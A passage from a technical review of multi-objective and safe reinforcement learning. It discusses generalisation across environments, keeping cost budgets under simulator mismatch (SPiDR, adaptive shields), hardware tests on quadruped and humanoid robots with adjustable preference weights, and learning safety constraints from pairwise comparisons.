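| Super Mario Bros | Stage of the game | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Locomotion results were not consistently better or worse than the others. By the generalisation ratio, the best and worst results both come from outside locomotion. Hopper scored twice as high as HalfCheetah, although each has eight varying parameters, and Humanoid, which has 30, also scored higher than HalfCheetah. The ranking also changes with the measure, so any claim that locomotion transfers better than games, or the reverse, would depend heavily on which measure was used. Super Mario Bros is last by the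 generalisation ratio but fourth by the utility ratio, ahead of HalfCheetah, while LavaGrid drops from fourth to last.

The failures in the two games look different. Agents scored almost nothing on a Mario stage that Teoh and colleagues had kept out of training, even though it looked like a mixture of three other stages. This suggests that the agents had memorised sequences of moves for particular stages. In LavaGrid, where the agent must collect three goals without touching lava, a specialist took the best route through one layout, while a generalist wandered at random and happened to pass over the goals.

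In HalfCheetah, much of the shortfall appeared even in standard conditions. The algorithm GPI-LS had a ratio of 0.10 in the hard environment and 0.14 on the slippery floor, but still only 0.26 with the standard body and floor. Training on every environment seems to have left it far behind the specialists in the standard one. These low scores are mostly for conditions within the training range, so they don't show how the policies would do in unfamiliar environments. They also don't show how a policy trained on one floor would do on another, since every generalist was trained on many.

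One possible cause is the archive that several of the algorithms keep. An archive stores the best policies found so far and deletes any that another policy dominates, normally without recording the context of each test. Suppose the agent tries policy B on a dry floor and policy E on a wet one. It records returns of 7 and −3 for B and 6 and −4 for E, so it deletes E, even though it will need E whenever the floor is wet. The archive fills up with policies that happened to be tested in easy environments. Testing both policies on both floors would avoid the mistake but would take more runs. But the archive can't be the whole explanation, because MORL/D, a family of algorithms that keep one, had the most consistent results in the study.

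### Beating a single-objective agent at its own task

Teoh and colleagues also trained SAC, the single-objective algorithm, on an ordinary combined reward. For Hopper, this reward is the sum of 1.5 times the forward speed, a small energy term and a bonus for staying upright. They scored the multi-objective agents by the same formula, even though those agents had not trained to maximise it. Several beat SAC by a wide margin in all six Hopper environments, and the leading multi-objective agents matched or beat it in many of the other domains.

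The likely reason is that one fixed reward called for different behaviour in different environments. These are the weights at which one MORL/D agent earned its highest combined reward:

| Environment | Speed | Torso height | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Slippery | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The agent leaned forward to run on the normal floor but stayed upright on the slippery floor, where leaning would have made it fall. SAC learned a single behaviour for all the environments and failed in the harsher ones.

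This is a real advantage of training with several objectives, but the comparison somewhat favors the multi-objective agents. The researchers tried many solutions in each environment and kept the one with the highest combined reward. SAC had as many attempts, but they all used the same strategy. The result therefore shows that the set contained a good policy for each floor, but choosing that policy on arrival is harder. A robot that had to find the right weights by trial and error might fall several times first.

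On a slippery floor, someone who wants a fast robot would have to put more weight on torso height, because putting it on speed would make the robot fall over. The weights would then have to reflect both what the user wants and what the floor is like.

### Later work on the same problem

*BEAVER* (Liu, Umenberger and Chen, 2025) applies the contextual formulation to heating and cooling buildings, where the goals are comfort and low energy cost. It tests C-MORL, the method that stores a set of policies, on five levels of wall insulation. Unlike the earlier study, it compares training in one building with training across many. Adding variety to the training did not consistently improve results. It raised the hypervolume from 8.49 to 8.59 (in tens of millions) in the most difficult building but lowered it slightly in two of the others.

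They also trained an agent in a warm marine climate and tested it in five others. Its hypervolume was 10.13 in the training climate, 10.00 in a hot, humid climate and 8.59 in a warm, humid one, which was the largest drop, at 15%. Part or all of that drop may arise because the warm, humid climate allows less comfort for the same money. Checking this would require dividing the raw hypervolume by that of a specialist trained in that climate.

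A more recent approach is to retrain briefly in the new environment. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one large network on recorded runs from five of the six D4MORL tasks, then gave it 1,000 training updates on a small set of runs from the sixth. It did better than both a network trained from scratch with the same number of updates and an existing multi-objective method that had the same preparation. This is encouraging because a new body is a bigger change than a wet floor. However, the network needs data from the new task before it can adapt, and the researchers have not yet separated what it learned about trade-offs from what it learned about movement in general.

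The ratio itself has been used less. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it for language models that write circuit designs, but its evaluation covers individual circuit problems instead of environments.

### Does the budget still hold?

The generalisation ratio, like the hypervolume it is based on, contains no safety limit, so an agent could score 1 in every context while exceeding its budget in all of them. The evidence on whether agents stay within budget comes from other studies, in which the agents have a single reward and no preference weights.

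The clearest numbers come from simulated diabetes patients. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe-learning algorithms that recommend insulin doses and meals. For each combination of age group and treatment type, each algorithm trained on one simulated patient and was tested on nine others, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently. The targets were to keep blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5.

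Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, and none met either target on the new ones. For those seven, the share of time that glucose stayed in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method, fell from 87% to 77%, and its risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did slightly better on new patients than on training patients, but it kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time with both groups, so a small gap between training and testing does not show that a policy is safe.

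Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and training on more data would presumably give better results. The targets are clinical measures rather than the cost used in training, so the results don't show how far each policy exceeded its formal budget. But every algorithm that looked safe in training failed the same targets on patients outside its training data, which is strong evidence against assuming that a budget met in one environment will be met in another.

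### Why an average over environments can mislead

*SPiDR* (As et al., 2025) explains why training on many environments, the obvious remedy, can fail if only the average cost must stay within the budget. In the running example, policy B had a cost of 20 on the dry floor and 28 on the wet one. If training uses each floor half the time, B averages 24 and satisfies a budget of 25. But for a customer whose floor is always wet, the robot exceeds the budget every day.

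The simulators may also all be slightly wrong. As and colleagues prove an upper bound on the true cost of a policy:

$$C_{\text{real}}\;\le\;C_{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D .$$

$C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average discounted cost in the randomised simulators. $D$ is the average difference between where the simulators and the real system would put the robot after one step, and $L$ is how sharply the robot's future cost can change with its position or speed. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=1$, a difference of 0.05 adds 4.95 to the bound. A policy with a simulated cost of 20 would then have a bound of 24.95, just within a budget of 25. At a difference of 0.1, the bound is 29.9 and no longer guarantees that the policy stays within budget, although the actual cost might still do so.

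Designers can't measure $D$ without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it by comparing several simulators with different physical properties. At each training step, it runs the same action in all of them and adds a penalty to the cost if their predictions differ. The policy learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends on details such as friction. In tests that moved policies from one simulated environment to another, and on two real robots, SPiDR consistently kept to its safety limits, while ordinary domain randomisation often did not.

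The proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the true mismatch. Disagreement among the simulators is a reasonable estimate of that mismatch when the real environment resembles the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same thing, such as a cable dragging behind the robot, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be close to zero.

### Checking actions in the new environment

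A run-time shield can respond to the environment the robot meets. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents one for the point robot and the car in the Safety Gym tasks. The shield estimates the current physics from recent movements and predicts what each of several proposed actions would do. It rejects actions that it predicts would bring the robot too close to a hazard, and it widens the safety margin when its recent predictions have been poor. If no action passes, it runs the one with the best safety score.

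The policies trained with gravity, mass, friction and other properties drawn from between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and included more obstacles. The cost limit was zero. Six existing safe-learning methods received the true physical values as an input, an advantage the shielded policies did not have. Even so, two of the six kept costs low only by giving up much of their reward, and the others were erratic. The shield worked best when training also penalized risky actions, and this combination balanced reward and safety better than the existing methods did. An episode with the car took 18% to 39% longer to run.

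The shield's theorem limits unsafe behaviour but does not rule it out. With the 2% prediction failure rate that the researchers chose, the policy can be unsafe on up to 2% of steps in the long run, or 20 in every 1,000, even if a safe action is always available. That is not far below Safety Gym's usual budget of 25. The limit is higher if safe actions are sometimes unavailable. The changed physics and the extra obstacles were tested together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the existing methods' problems.

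In the diabetes simulator, a predictive shield raised the share of time glucose stayed in the target range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that gained most. It was less reliable for patients with type 2 diabetes and no insulin pump, for whom three of the eight algorithms produced more variable glucose with the shield than without it. The researchers also switched off the shield's predictions when glucose was between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, because small errors there caused repeated overcorrections. Low blood glucose begins at 70, so the learned policy acts without those predictions in part of the range where a mistake could be most harmful.

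Both shields choose among actions to which the policy assigns high probability, and the diabetes shield did little for PCPO, whose proposed actions were poor. If a policy has adjustable weights, a setting that strongly favours speed may make nearly all its proposed actions fast, leaving the shield few safe ones on a wet floor. An independent fallback, such as a controller that stops the robot, would not depend on the policy's proposals, but it would still have to work on the wet floor.

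## What happens on real robots?

A policy moved from a simulator to a physical robot also enters a changed environment, but nobody has a list of the changes. The motors may respond slightly late, the feet may grip differently, and the body may weigh more than the simulated one. Engineers call the resulting difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap. Several teams have let a user change the preference weights on a real robot without setting a limit on harm. Another team has enforced a limit on real robots, but each robot had only one reward.

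### Three objectives on a Unitree Go2

*PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) gave the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, a single policy with three adjustable objectives: tracking, which rewards moving and turning at the commanded speed; stability, which penalizes tilting, rocking and bouncing; and efficiency, which penalizes high torques and jerky movements.

Another group of reward terms stays the same whatever the user asks for. These terms encourage the robot to lift its feet properly, use all four of them and stay near its normal posture. The training reward at each step is

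$$r = w_{\text{track}}\,r_{\text{track}}+w_{\text{stab}}\,r_{\text{stab}}+w_{\text{eff}}\,r_{\text{eff}}+r_{\text{fixed}} .$$

When Mousa and colleagues removed the fixed terms, the hypervolume rose from 0.69 to 0.91, but simulated falls rose from 6.0% to 13.1% and the robot could not walk properly when the weights heavily favored efficiency. A team choosing its policy by hypervolume would have picked one that fell more than twice as often. When they instead made the fixed terms a fourth objective with its own weight, falls reached 21.8%. Because the fixed terms are only rewards, they discourage a bad gait but don't limit how bad it can get.

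The team then tried 100 sets of weights, each on 1,024 simulated robots for 20 seconds, with disturbances. Putting more weight on an objective generally produced a higher return on it. The rank correlation between weight and return, the same kind that de las Heras Molins and colleagues applied to games, averaged 0.843, with 0.93 for efficiency, 0.83 for stability and 0.77 for tracking.

The robots fell in 7.5% of these runs on average, but the falls were concentrated near the most aggressive preferences, so the risk at those settings is higher. This may be partly because the policy was not trained on them. Every objective had a weight of at least 0.1 during training, because a robot with no reward for following commands is unlikely to learn to walk. The test weights came from the whole range, and the training range covers only 49% of it (0.7 squared), so about half of the tests used trade-offs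 the policy had not been trained on. A designer could block those trade-offs.

### What changed on the hardware

For the hardware tests, Mousa and colleagues used the same policy without retraining, in a room with motion-capture cameras. They compared equal weights with three settings that put 0.8 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. Under each setting, the robot followed a recorded command sequence, a fast joystick course and a slow joystick course. They ran each of these 12 combinations five times. The table shows how each specialised setting changed the quantity it was meant to improve, compared with equal weights.

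| Setting | Quantity | Recorded commands | Fast joystick | Slow joystick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Energy per metre | −17.9% | −30.4% | −11.3% |
| Tracking | Position error | −24.2% | −25.5% | −38.7% |
| Stability | Largest body tilt | −19.4% | −59.0% | −8.7% |

All nine changes are in the right direction, so the weights still worked after the move to a real robot. The paper's abstract gives the largest figure in each row. All three come from runs that a person drove by joystick, so some of the difference may come from the driving. The recorded commands were identical for every setting, so those runs give a fairer estimate of the improvement, roughly a fifth to a quarter.

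The settings also changed things the user hadn't asked about. With the recorded commands, the robot used 36% more energy under the tracking setting than under equal weights and tilted its body 43% further. The next table gives the largest tilt in degrees, averaged over the five trials.

| Setting | Recorded commands | Fast joystick | Slow joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 11.2 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
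| Efficiency | 10.7 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Stability | 9.1 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Tracking | 16.1 | 12.2 | 8.4 |

Suppose the robot carries an open container that spills at 14 degrees. With the recorded commands, only the tracking setting would spill it. On the fast course, equal weights would spill it but tracking would not. An operator therefore could not assume that a setting that was safe on one course would be safe on the other. The high tilt for equal weights on the fast course also explains much of the 59% improvement, since even the efficiency setting reduced tilt by more than a third there.

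The clearest failure came from the stability setting on the slow course. The body stayed level, but the velocity error was 2.2 metres per second, more than twice the fastest forward command used in training. With equal weights, the error was 0.33. Mousa and colleagues treat the result as a failure near standstill and don't explain its cause. The robot may have lurched while its body stayed level, which would endanger anyone beside it, but a fault in the velocity measurement could also produce such a figure.

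The team also disturbed the robot on a slippery surface. In one case, it spun about 230 degrees before recovering. They used only equal weights and did not measure the forces, so these tests don't show whether the robot would recover as well under other preferences. The hardware results don't include a count of falls. At the simulated rate, the robot would fall four or five times in 60 trials, though the simulated runs were probably rougher. With five trials per condition, the team does not claim statistical significance. They also say their method is meant for changes in what the operator wants, not in how the environment behaves.

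### A robot that sets its own weights

On another Go2, the weights change without a user setting them. Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had the robot carry loose, stacked boxes on a flat board over slopes and steps. The policy has one weight for moving as commanded and one for keeping the boxes in place. The researchers trained the policy, froze it, and then trained a second network to choose the weights as the robot walks.

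The robot has no sensor for the boxes, so the second network relies on the movements of the body and joints. It changes the weights less often than the policy moves the legs, and its training penalises sudden changes. Across eight real tasks, the adjustable policy had an average success rate of 85%, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained with one fixed reward. Some tasks used box arrangements that were not in the training. Part of the advantage may come from the larger scale of training, since the adjustable policy trained in twice as many simulated environments on twice as many graphics cards.

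A dropped box would naturally count as a safety cost, but Namura and colleagues treat it as a penalty within one of the two objectives. The weight on that objective can decrease while the robot is walking, and nothing caps the chance of a drop. Designers also set the reward that trains the second network, so the robot adapts to the terrain according to their priorities. A customer whose boxes contain glass has no direct way to tell the robot.

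### What humanoid studies measured

A fall is more serious for a tall robot than for a quadruped. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, had an adult-sized humanoid, the Booster T1, trade off following its commands against yielding to a person who pushes or pulls it. They converted each force into the velocity it should cause, so that both objectives use the same units. If a person pulls the robot backwards while the command is to walk forwards, the weights on the two objectives determine which way it goes.

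To measure this on hardware, the team put all the weight on yielding and pulled the robot with a force meter. It moved at about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. With a standard walking policy, moving it took more than 25 newtons and often more than the meter's limit of 30. That is a large and useful difference for someone who needs to move a robot out of the way. However, the test compared only two policies, with the adjustable one at a single setting. Leng and colleagues describe and film how the real robot's behaviour changes with its weights, but they don't measure it. They also filmed the robot being led across grass and rough ground, and it stayed upright when they swung balls of up to 5 kilograms into it.

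Their simulated tests suggest that training across many preferences helped the robot stay upright even when the user gave yielding no priority. Under 40-newton pushes, the standard policy stayed upright in 9 of 20 runs. The adjustable policy stayed upright in 18 of 20 when set entirely to follow commands, and in all 20 when set entirely to yield. *PROMO* has a similar result. With its objectives weighted equally, its policy fell in 7.4% of simulated runs, compared with 11.0% for a similar policy trained only with that weighting. Mousa and colleagues think that practising a wider range of behaviour may be the reason, but they have not tested this directly.

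Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk and to get up from the floor. It trades resistance to pushes against stride length when walking and against energy use when getting up. The figures below are from simulation, with 1,000 robots at each setting. The last column shows how often the robot stayed standing after a strong push.

| Weight on energy / resistance | Energy used (joules) | Stayed standing |
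|---|---|---|
| 1.00 / 0.00 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 481 | 68% |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 583 | 92% |
| 0.00 / 1.00 | 666 | 97% |

The results on the real G1 are photographs and descriptions without numbers. With all the weight on energy, the robot gets up gently and then quickly loses its balance when someone pushes it. With all the weight on resistance, it withstands the same push. The tests therefore confirm the direction of the simulated result but not its size. They also show that a user who wants to save battery can choose a setting that leaves the robot prone to falling when pushed. If designers allowed falls after at most 10% of strong pushes, only the last two settings in the table would qualify.

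Janwani and colleagues report no hardware results for their six-objective humanoid policy. Its walking controller is based on an earlier one that ran on the real BRUCE robot, and the simulated training varies the physics in the same way. But the earlier controller corrected planned movements, whereas the new policy commands the joints directly, so the earlier success on the robot may not carry over. In simulation, policies that swung the arms walked faster and more efficiently than those that held them rigid, which would be interesting to check on the real robot.

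*AMOR*, from Disney Research, uses adjustable weights to help cross the sim-to-real gap. The robot imitates a reference motion, and the weights set how closely it must match different parts of that motion, such as the angles of the upper body, lower body and feet. An engineer who sees a motion fail on the robot can adjust the weights and try again without retraining. This saves a lot of time, since Janwani and colleagues report that one seven-objective training run for this method took five days. In the hardware demonstration, a robot character performs highly dynamic motions with weights tuned this way. The demonstration is good evidence that adjustable policies are useful to engineers, but because the weights concern imitation, it provides little evidence about keeping harm within a limit.

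The 2025 robots also cast doubt on the claim in *PROMO* that its Go2 tests were, to the team's knowledge, the first real-robot demonstration of preference weights over "semantic" objectives, meaning ones an operator would understand. Leng and colleagues had already put a policy with adjustable weights on a humanoid, and following a command or yielding to a push seems as easy to understand as stability. *PCHC* similarly describes earlier multi-objective work on robot control as confined to toy problems, which overlooks that humanoid and *AMOR*. *PROMO*'s more distinctive contribution is measuring several preference settings on the same robot under identical commands.

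### Why simulated costs can be too low

None of these studies tested whether a cost limit that holds in simulation also holds on the robot, but a study of the SPiDR method by As and colleagues did. Their paper covers the averaging problem seen with the wet floor, as well as a case in which every simulator is wrong in the same direction.

The robot chooses once between a bold and a cautious action, then stays forever in either a busy state, where every step brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or a quiet state with neither. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 54.45, and simulators that underestimate the chance of reaching the busy state by 0.05.

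| Action | Chance of busy state, simulated | Chance of busy state, real | Cost, simulated | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.55 | 0.60 | 54.45 | 59.40 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.55 | 49.50 | 54.45 |

Both actions are within budget in simulation, so training selects the bold one, which earns more reward. On the real robot, that action exceeds the budget by almost 5. Averaging over more simulators doesn't help if they all have the same error.

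Training can make such errors worse because it steers the policy towards reward wherever the simulated cost is low, including places where the cost is low only because the simulator is wrong. Varying the simulated physics more widely may not fix this. In a simulated driving task, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation still broke the limit in the test environment. That environment included tyre forces that the training simulator left out and that no throttle setting could reproduce.

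### Adding disagreement to the cost

SPiDR replaces the cost $c$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,\upsilon(s,a),\qquad \upsilon(s,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the value that simulator $i$ predicts for the $j$th measurement of the next state, such as a joint's speed. For each action, the program calculates how widely the $n$ simulators' predictions vary for each measurement and adds up the results. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the program penalizes this disagreement.

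For example, suppose three simulators predict forward speeds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and tilts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each set of predictions has a variance of about 0.0067, so $\upsilon$ is about 0.013. If $\lambda$ is 30, the step costs an extra 0.4 even if nothing unsafe happens. If the predictions differed by a tenth as much, the extra cost would be only 0.004. A policy with an ordinary cost of 20 that took 50 steps with the extra cost of 0.4 would have a total cost of 40, which is over a budget of 25.

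The method needs few changes to an existing training program. In tests on three simulated bodies, eight simulators were enough to keep the policies within their constraints, and using 32 slowed training only slightly.

### What the theorem requires

Under the main theorem, a policy trained with a large enough penalty will keep its average discounted cost within the budget on the real system. The penalty is large enough if it covers the possible effect of the worst simulator's mismatch with reality, for every state and action. The theorem also assumes that the expected future cost changes gradually with the robot's state, both in reality and in every simulator, that the mismatch is finite, and that some policy can meet the budget with the penalty included.

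A second theorem relates that mismatch to the disagreement between simulators, which designers can calculate. With a chosen level of confidence, the worst mismatch is at most

$$C_1\,\upsilon(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far reality, or any one simulator, can differ from the average of the simulators. The theorem also assumes that the robot's possible states lie within a bounded region and that the simulators never agree perfectly.

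Running more simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. A large enough $\lambda$ can compensate for $\varepsilon$, because the disagreement never falls to zero under these assumptions. But choosing that $\lambda$ requires some idea of how wrong the simulators are, which is the original problem. The constants also depend on the number of possible states, and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why the method should work than for certifying a particular robot.

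### The race car and the quadruped

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular area. The safety measure weighted each collision by the car's kinetic energy, so hitting an obstacle at twice the speed counted four times as much. This is much closer to measuring damage than the velocity tasks, which count speeding the same however far the robot exceeds the limit.

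In five trials per policy, cars trained with ordinary domain randomisation greatly exceeded a limit that they had met in simulation. Cars trained with SPiDR stayed within the limit. They also earned more reward, because they drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the goal.

The team also tried the simplest alternative, a tighter budget during training. Even with a budget of zero, the car exceeded the original budget on the real track, because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the tighter budget. A tighter budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR requires it mainly where the simulators disagree.

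The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other and cause a fall or damage the robot. The researchers chose this cost partly because the robot measures its joint angles reliably, so they could check the limit on the hardware.

Over ten trials per policy, the result was the same as for the car. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the robot, while SPiDR met it in both. The two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to hardware. The pattern also held when the team used PPO instead of SAC, so it doesn't seem to depend on one training algorithm. The SPiDR robot completed every trial without falling.

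RAMU, another method designed for uncertain physics, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This comparison is less informative because RAMU trained in a single simulated environment. In tests by Raffin and colleagues, a policy trained without domain randomisation barely moved on a real quadruped.

These are the strongest hardware results on cost limits among the studies here. SPiDR is described as "zero-shot", meaning safe on first contact with the real system, but its final $\lambda$ depends on real-world data. The team started with a large value and lowered it over successive runs on the real robot until the measured cost came close to the budget. A large enough starting value makes the first run safe, and the later runs recover performance. A team that can't risk a violation would have to stop lowering $\lambda$ early and accept a more cautious robot.

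The Go1's limit protects the robot, not a bystander, as did the limits Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used in simulation. Earlier legged-robot studies that used constraints offer even less evidence of safety, according to As and colleagues, because they mainly used the constraints to shape gait style and checked them in simulation.

### Changing the weights and keeping the limit

A brief search of preprints found no hardware test that changes the preference weights while enforcing a cost budget, although one may exist. *PROMO* changes the weights without a budget, and *SPiDR* enforces a budget for one fixed reward. The safe multi-objective theory of Li and colleagues covers both changing weights and a budget, but includes no experiments.

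The two approaches look compatible. The proof for SPiDR shows that, with a large enough penalty, the penalised cost in simulation is at least the real cost for every policy, whatever reward it is trained on. A designer could therefore add the same penalty when training a preference-conditioned policy, and the guarantee would apply at each set of preference weights where the policy kept the penalised cost within budget.

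Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult in practice because a value that works at equal weights has been checked only against the movements the robot makes at those weights. With most of the weight on tracking, *PROMO*'s robot took larger steps and changed its motor commands more abruptly, and the simulators may model those movements inaccurately in ways the earlier runs didn't reveal. The designer would have to repeat the hardware checks across the range of weights, or keep $\lambda$ high enough for the most aggressive setting and lose some performance at the others. The changes in body tilt on the Go2 suggest that the checks should also cover different speeds and courses.

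Robots that handle objects raise the same issue. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an average success rate of 75% on four real tasks, including setting a table and folding shorts, against 37% for the next best method. In one task, the robot places a cube in a bowl, and changing at run time which reward it pursues changes which bowl it chooses. Preferences can therefore be adjusted on real robots outside locomotion, but the scores measure only whether the robot finished the task, not whether it knocked anything over while doing it.

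## What has been tested outside locomotion?

The cost on the Go1 was a joint angle, which an engineer can write as a formula. Dangerous driving and harmful advice are much harder to put into a formula, though people can often say which of two examples is worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* presents PbCRL, a method that learns both the cost and the limit from such comparisons, and tests it on simulated robots, a driving simulator and a language model.

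### Learning the limit from comparisons

For each pair of recorded runs, PbCRL receives labels showing which run is safer and whether each one is safe. It uses them to fit a cost function in which zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. The labels don't show how far over the limit an unsafe run went. The invented example below shows why that matters.

| Run | True cost minus the limit | Learned cost |
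|---|---|---|
| First | −20 | −20 |
| Second | −10 | −10 |
| Third | +75 | +10 |
| Average | +15 | −6.7 |

The learned costs match every judgement and every label. But a policy that produces these three runs equally often looks safe under the learned costs, even though its true average cost is 15 over the limit. According to the paper, real safety costs are often distributed this way, because a robot that hits one obstacle tends to stay among hazards and hit more.

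PbCRL's remedy is a "dead zone". Training pushes the estimated cost of an unsafe run above a positive margin instead of just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the cost distribution. As the policy learns, the program adjusts the margin until the cost model classes about as many runs as unsafe as the labels do. This helps, but matching the share of unsafe runs doesn't show how bad those runs were. Of the four starting margins tested, a margin of 1 worked best and a margin of 2 made the policy too cautious. The researchers could see this because they had the true costs, which a team working only from human labels would lack.

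The robot tests used three velocity tasks and three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The table gives average reward, then average cost, over five seeds. "Standard comparisons" uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The last column shows a standard safe-learning method that received the true cost.

| Task | Limit | PbCRL | Standard comparisons | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,494 / 5.58 | 2,619 / 4.82 |
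| Walker2d | 5 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,807 / 4.91 | 3,057 / 4.88 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 5,948 / 5.89 | 5,876 / 5.03 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 23.5 / 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 4.8 / 36.2 |
| Button | 40 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | 9.0 / 38.3 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks, while the standard model's was over it on five. PbCRL earned less reward, however, by as much as a third on Push. Its average cost on Push was 34.9 against a limit of 35 and varied by about 3 between seeds, so some of the trained policies were probably over the limit.

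A program, rather than a person, produced all the labels from the true cost, with a budget of 20,000 queries per task. PbCRL used 18,000 of them before training the policy and the other 2,000 on runs from the policy as it learned. Without those last 2,000, the average cost rose to 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit, because the learned cost became unreliable as the policy moved away from the behaviour in the original labels. New preference weights would also change the policy's behaviour, so a team that let users change them might need new labels too. PbCRL's tests kept one reward and one limit throughout.

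### Driving and traffic

The driving simulator has two highway tasks, getting past a blocked road and changing lanes. The car earns reward for progress towards its destination and incurs a cost for leaving the road, speeding or getting too close to another vehicle. With the cost limit set at 0.1, PbCRL's average cost was 0.07 on the blocked road and 0.08 when changing lanes. The standard comparison model went over the limit, and a third method, RLSF, drove so cautiously that it lost reward. The labels again came from the simulator's formula. This fairly tests whether comparisons can recover a known limit, but the formula may not match what passengers feel is dangerous.

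They may also be unable to choose between two drives when one is faster and the other keeps a wider gap. The usual practice is to discard such answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats "incomparable" as a fourth possible answer, alongside a preference for either drive and a judgement that they are equally good. Its model adds up the differences between the drives to score a preference, and uses the spread of those differences to score incomparability.

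Suppose one drive is 3 points better than another on both speed and safety. With plausible settings for the model's constants, the person prefers it with a probability of 88%. If it is 3 points better on speed but 3 points worse on safety, the person calls the drives incomparable with a probability of 95%. The second answer is useful because it shows where the objectives conflict, but it also makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases gives a convex fitting problem, so a training program may settle on a poor solution. The work is theoretical and uses driving as an example, without testing the model on it.

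Traffic lights are closer to this report's subject because their trade-off does change after training. Transit signal priority holds a green light for an approaching bus, which delays other traffic. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) uses the 2019 algorithm of Yang, Sun and Narasimhan to train a network for each intersection that takes the weights on the objectives as an input. An operator can then change the weights without retraining. The system penalizes the agent for requesting infeasible signal changes but does not block them. This is acceptable in training, but at a real junction a separate controller would have to refuse the request.

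### Robot arms

Collecting human comparisons for every new task takes a lot of work, so *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses comparisons from earlier tasks. The researchers collected 100 comparisons on each of several simulated tasks, such as closing a window or opening a door. On a new task, the program pairs up the robot's own attempts, looks for earlier pairs that differed in a similar way, and copies their labels. For example, if people preferred the more direct approach to a window, the program will probably label the more direct approach as better when the robot has to sweep an object aside. Labels from weak matches count for less.

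Wang and colleagues trained two policies in simulation and ran them on a Kinova Jaco2 arm. The arm stacked one cube on another in 7 of 10 trials, and picked up an object and put it in a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method for transferring preferences, succeeded in 2 of 10 stacking trials and 1 of 10 container trials. The difference in total successes, 13 to 3, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The success rates are less certain, since 7 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

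The test had no safety cost or budget, so a cube that slipped gently onto the table counted the same as one the arm crushed. The robot adapted to a new task rather than a new trade-off, and its "preferences" were comparisons instead of weights.

Wang and colleagues found that the system had learned to favour attempts that made more progress towards the object and took a more direct path and, to a lesser extent, smoother attempts. These are sensible qualities in a robot arm, but they have little to do with grip force or the distance to a person's hand. They acknowledge that the method may not transfer preferences about qualities that never appeared in the earlier tasks. For example, if nobody was standing near the robot in those tasks, the system has no comparisons involving bystanders to copy.

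### Heating a house

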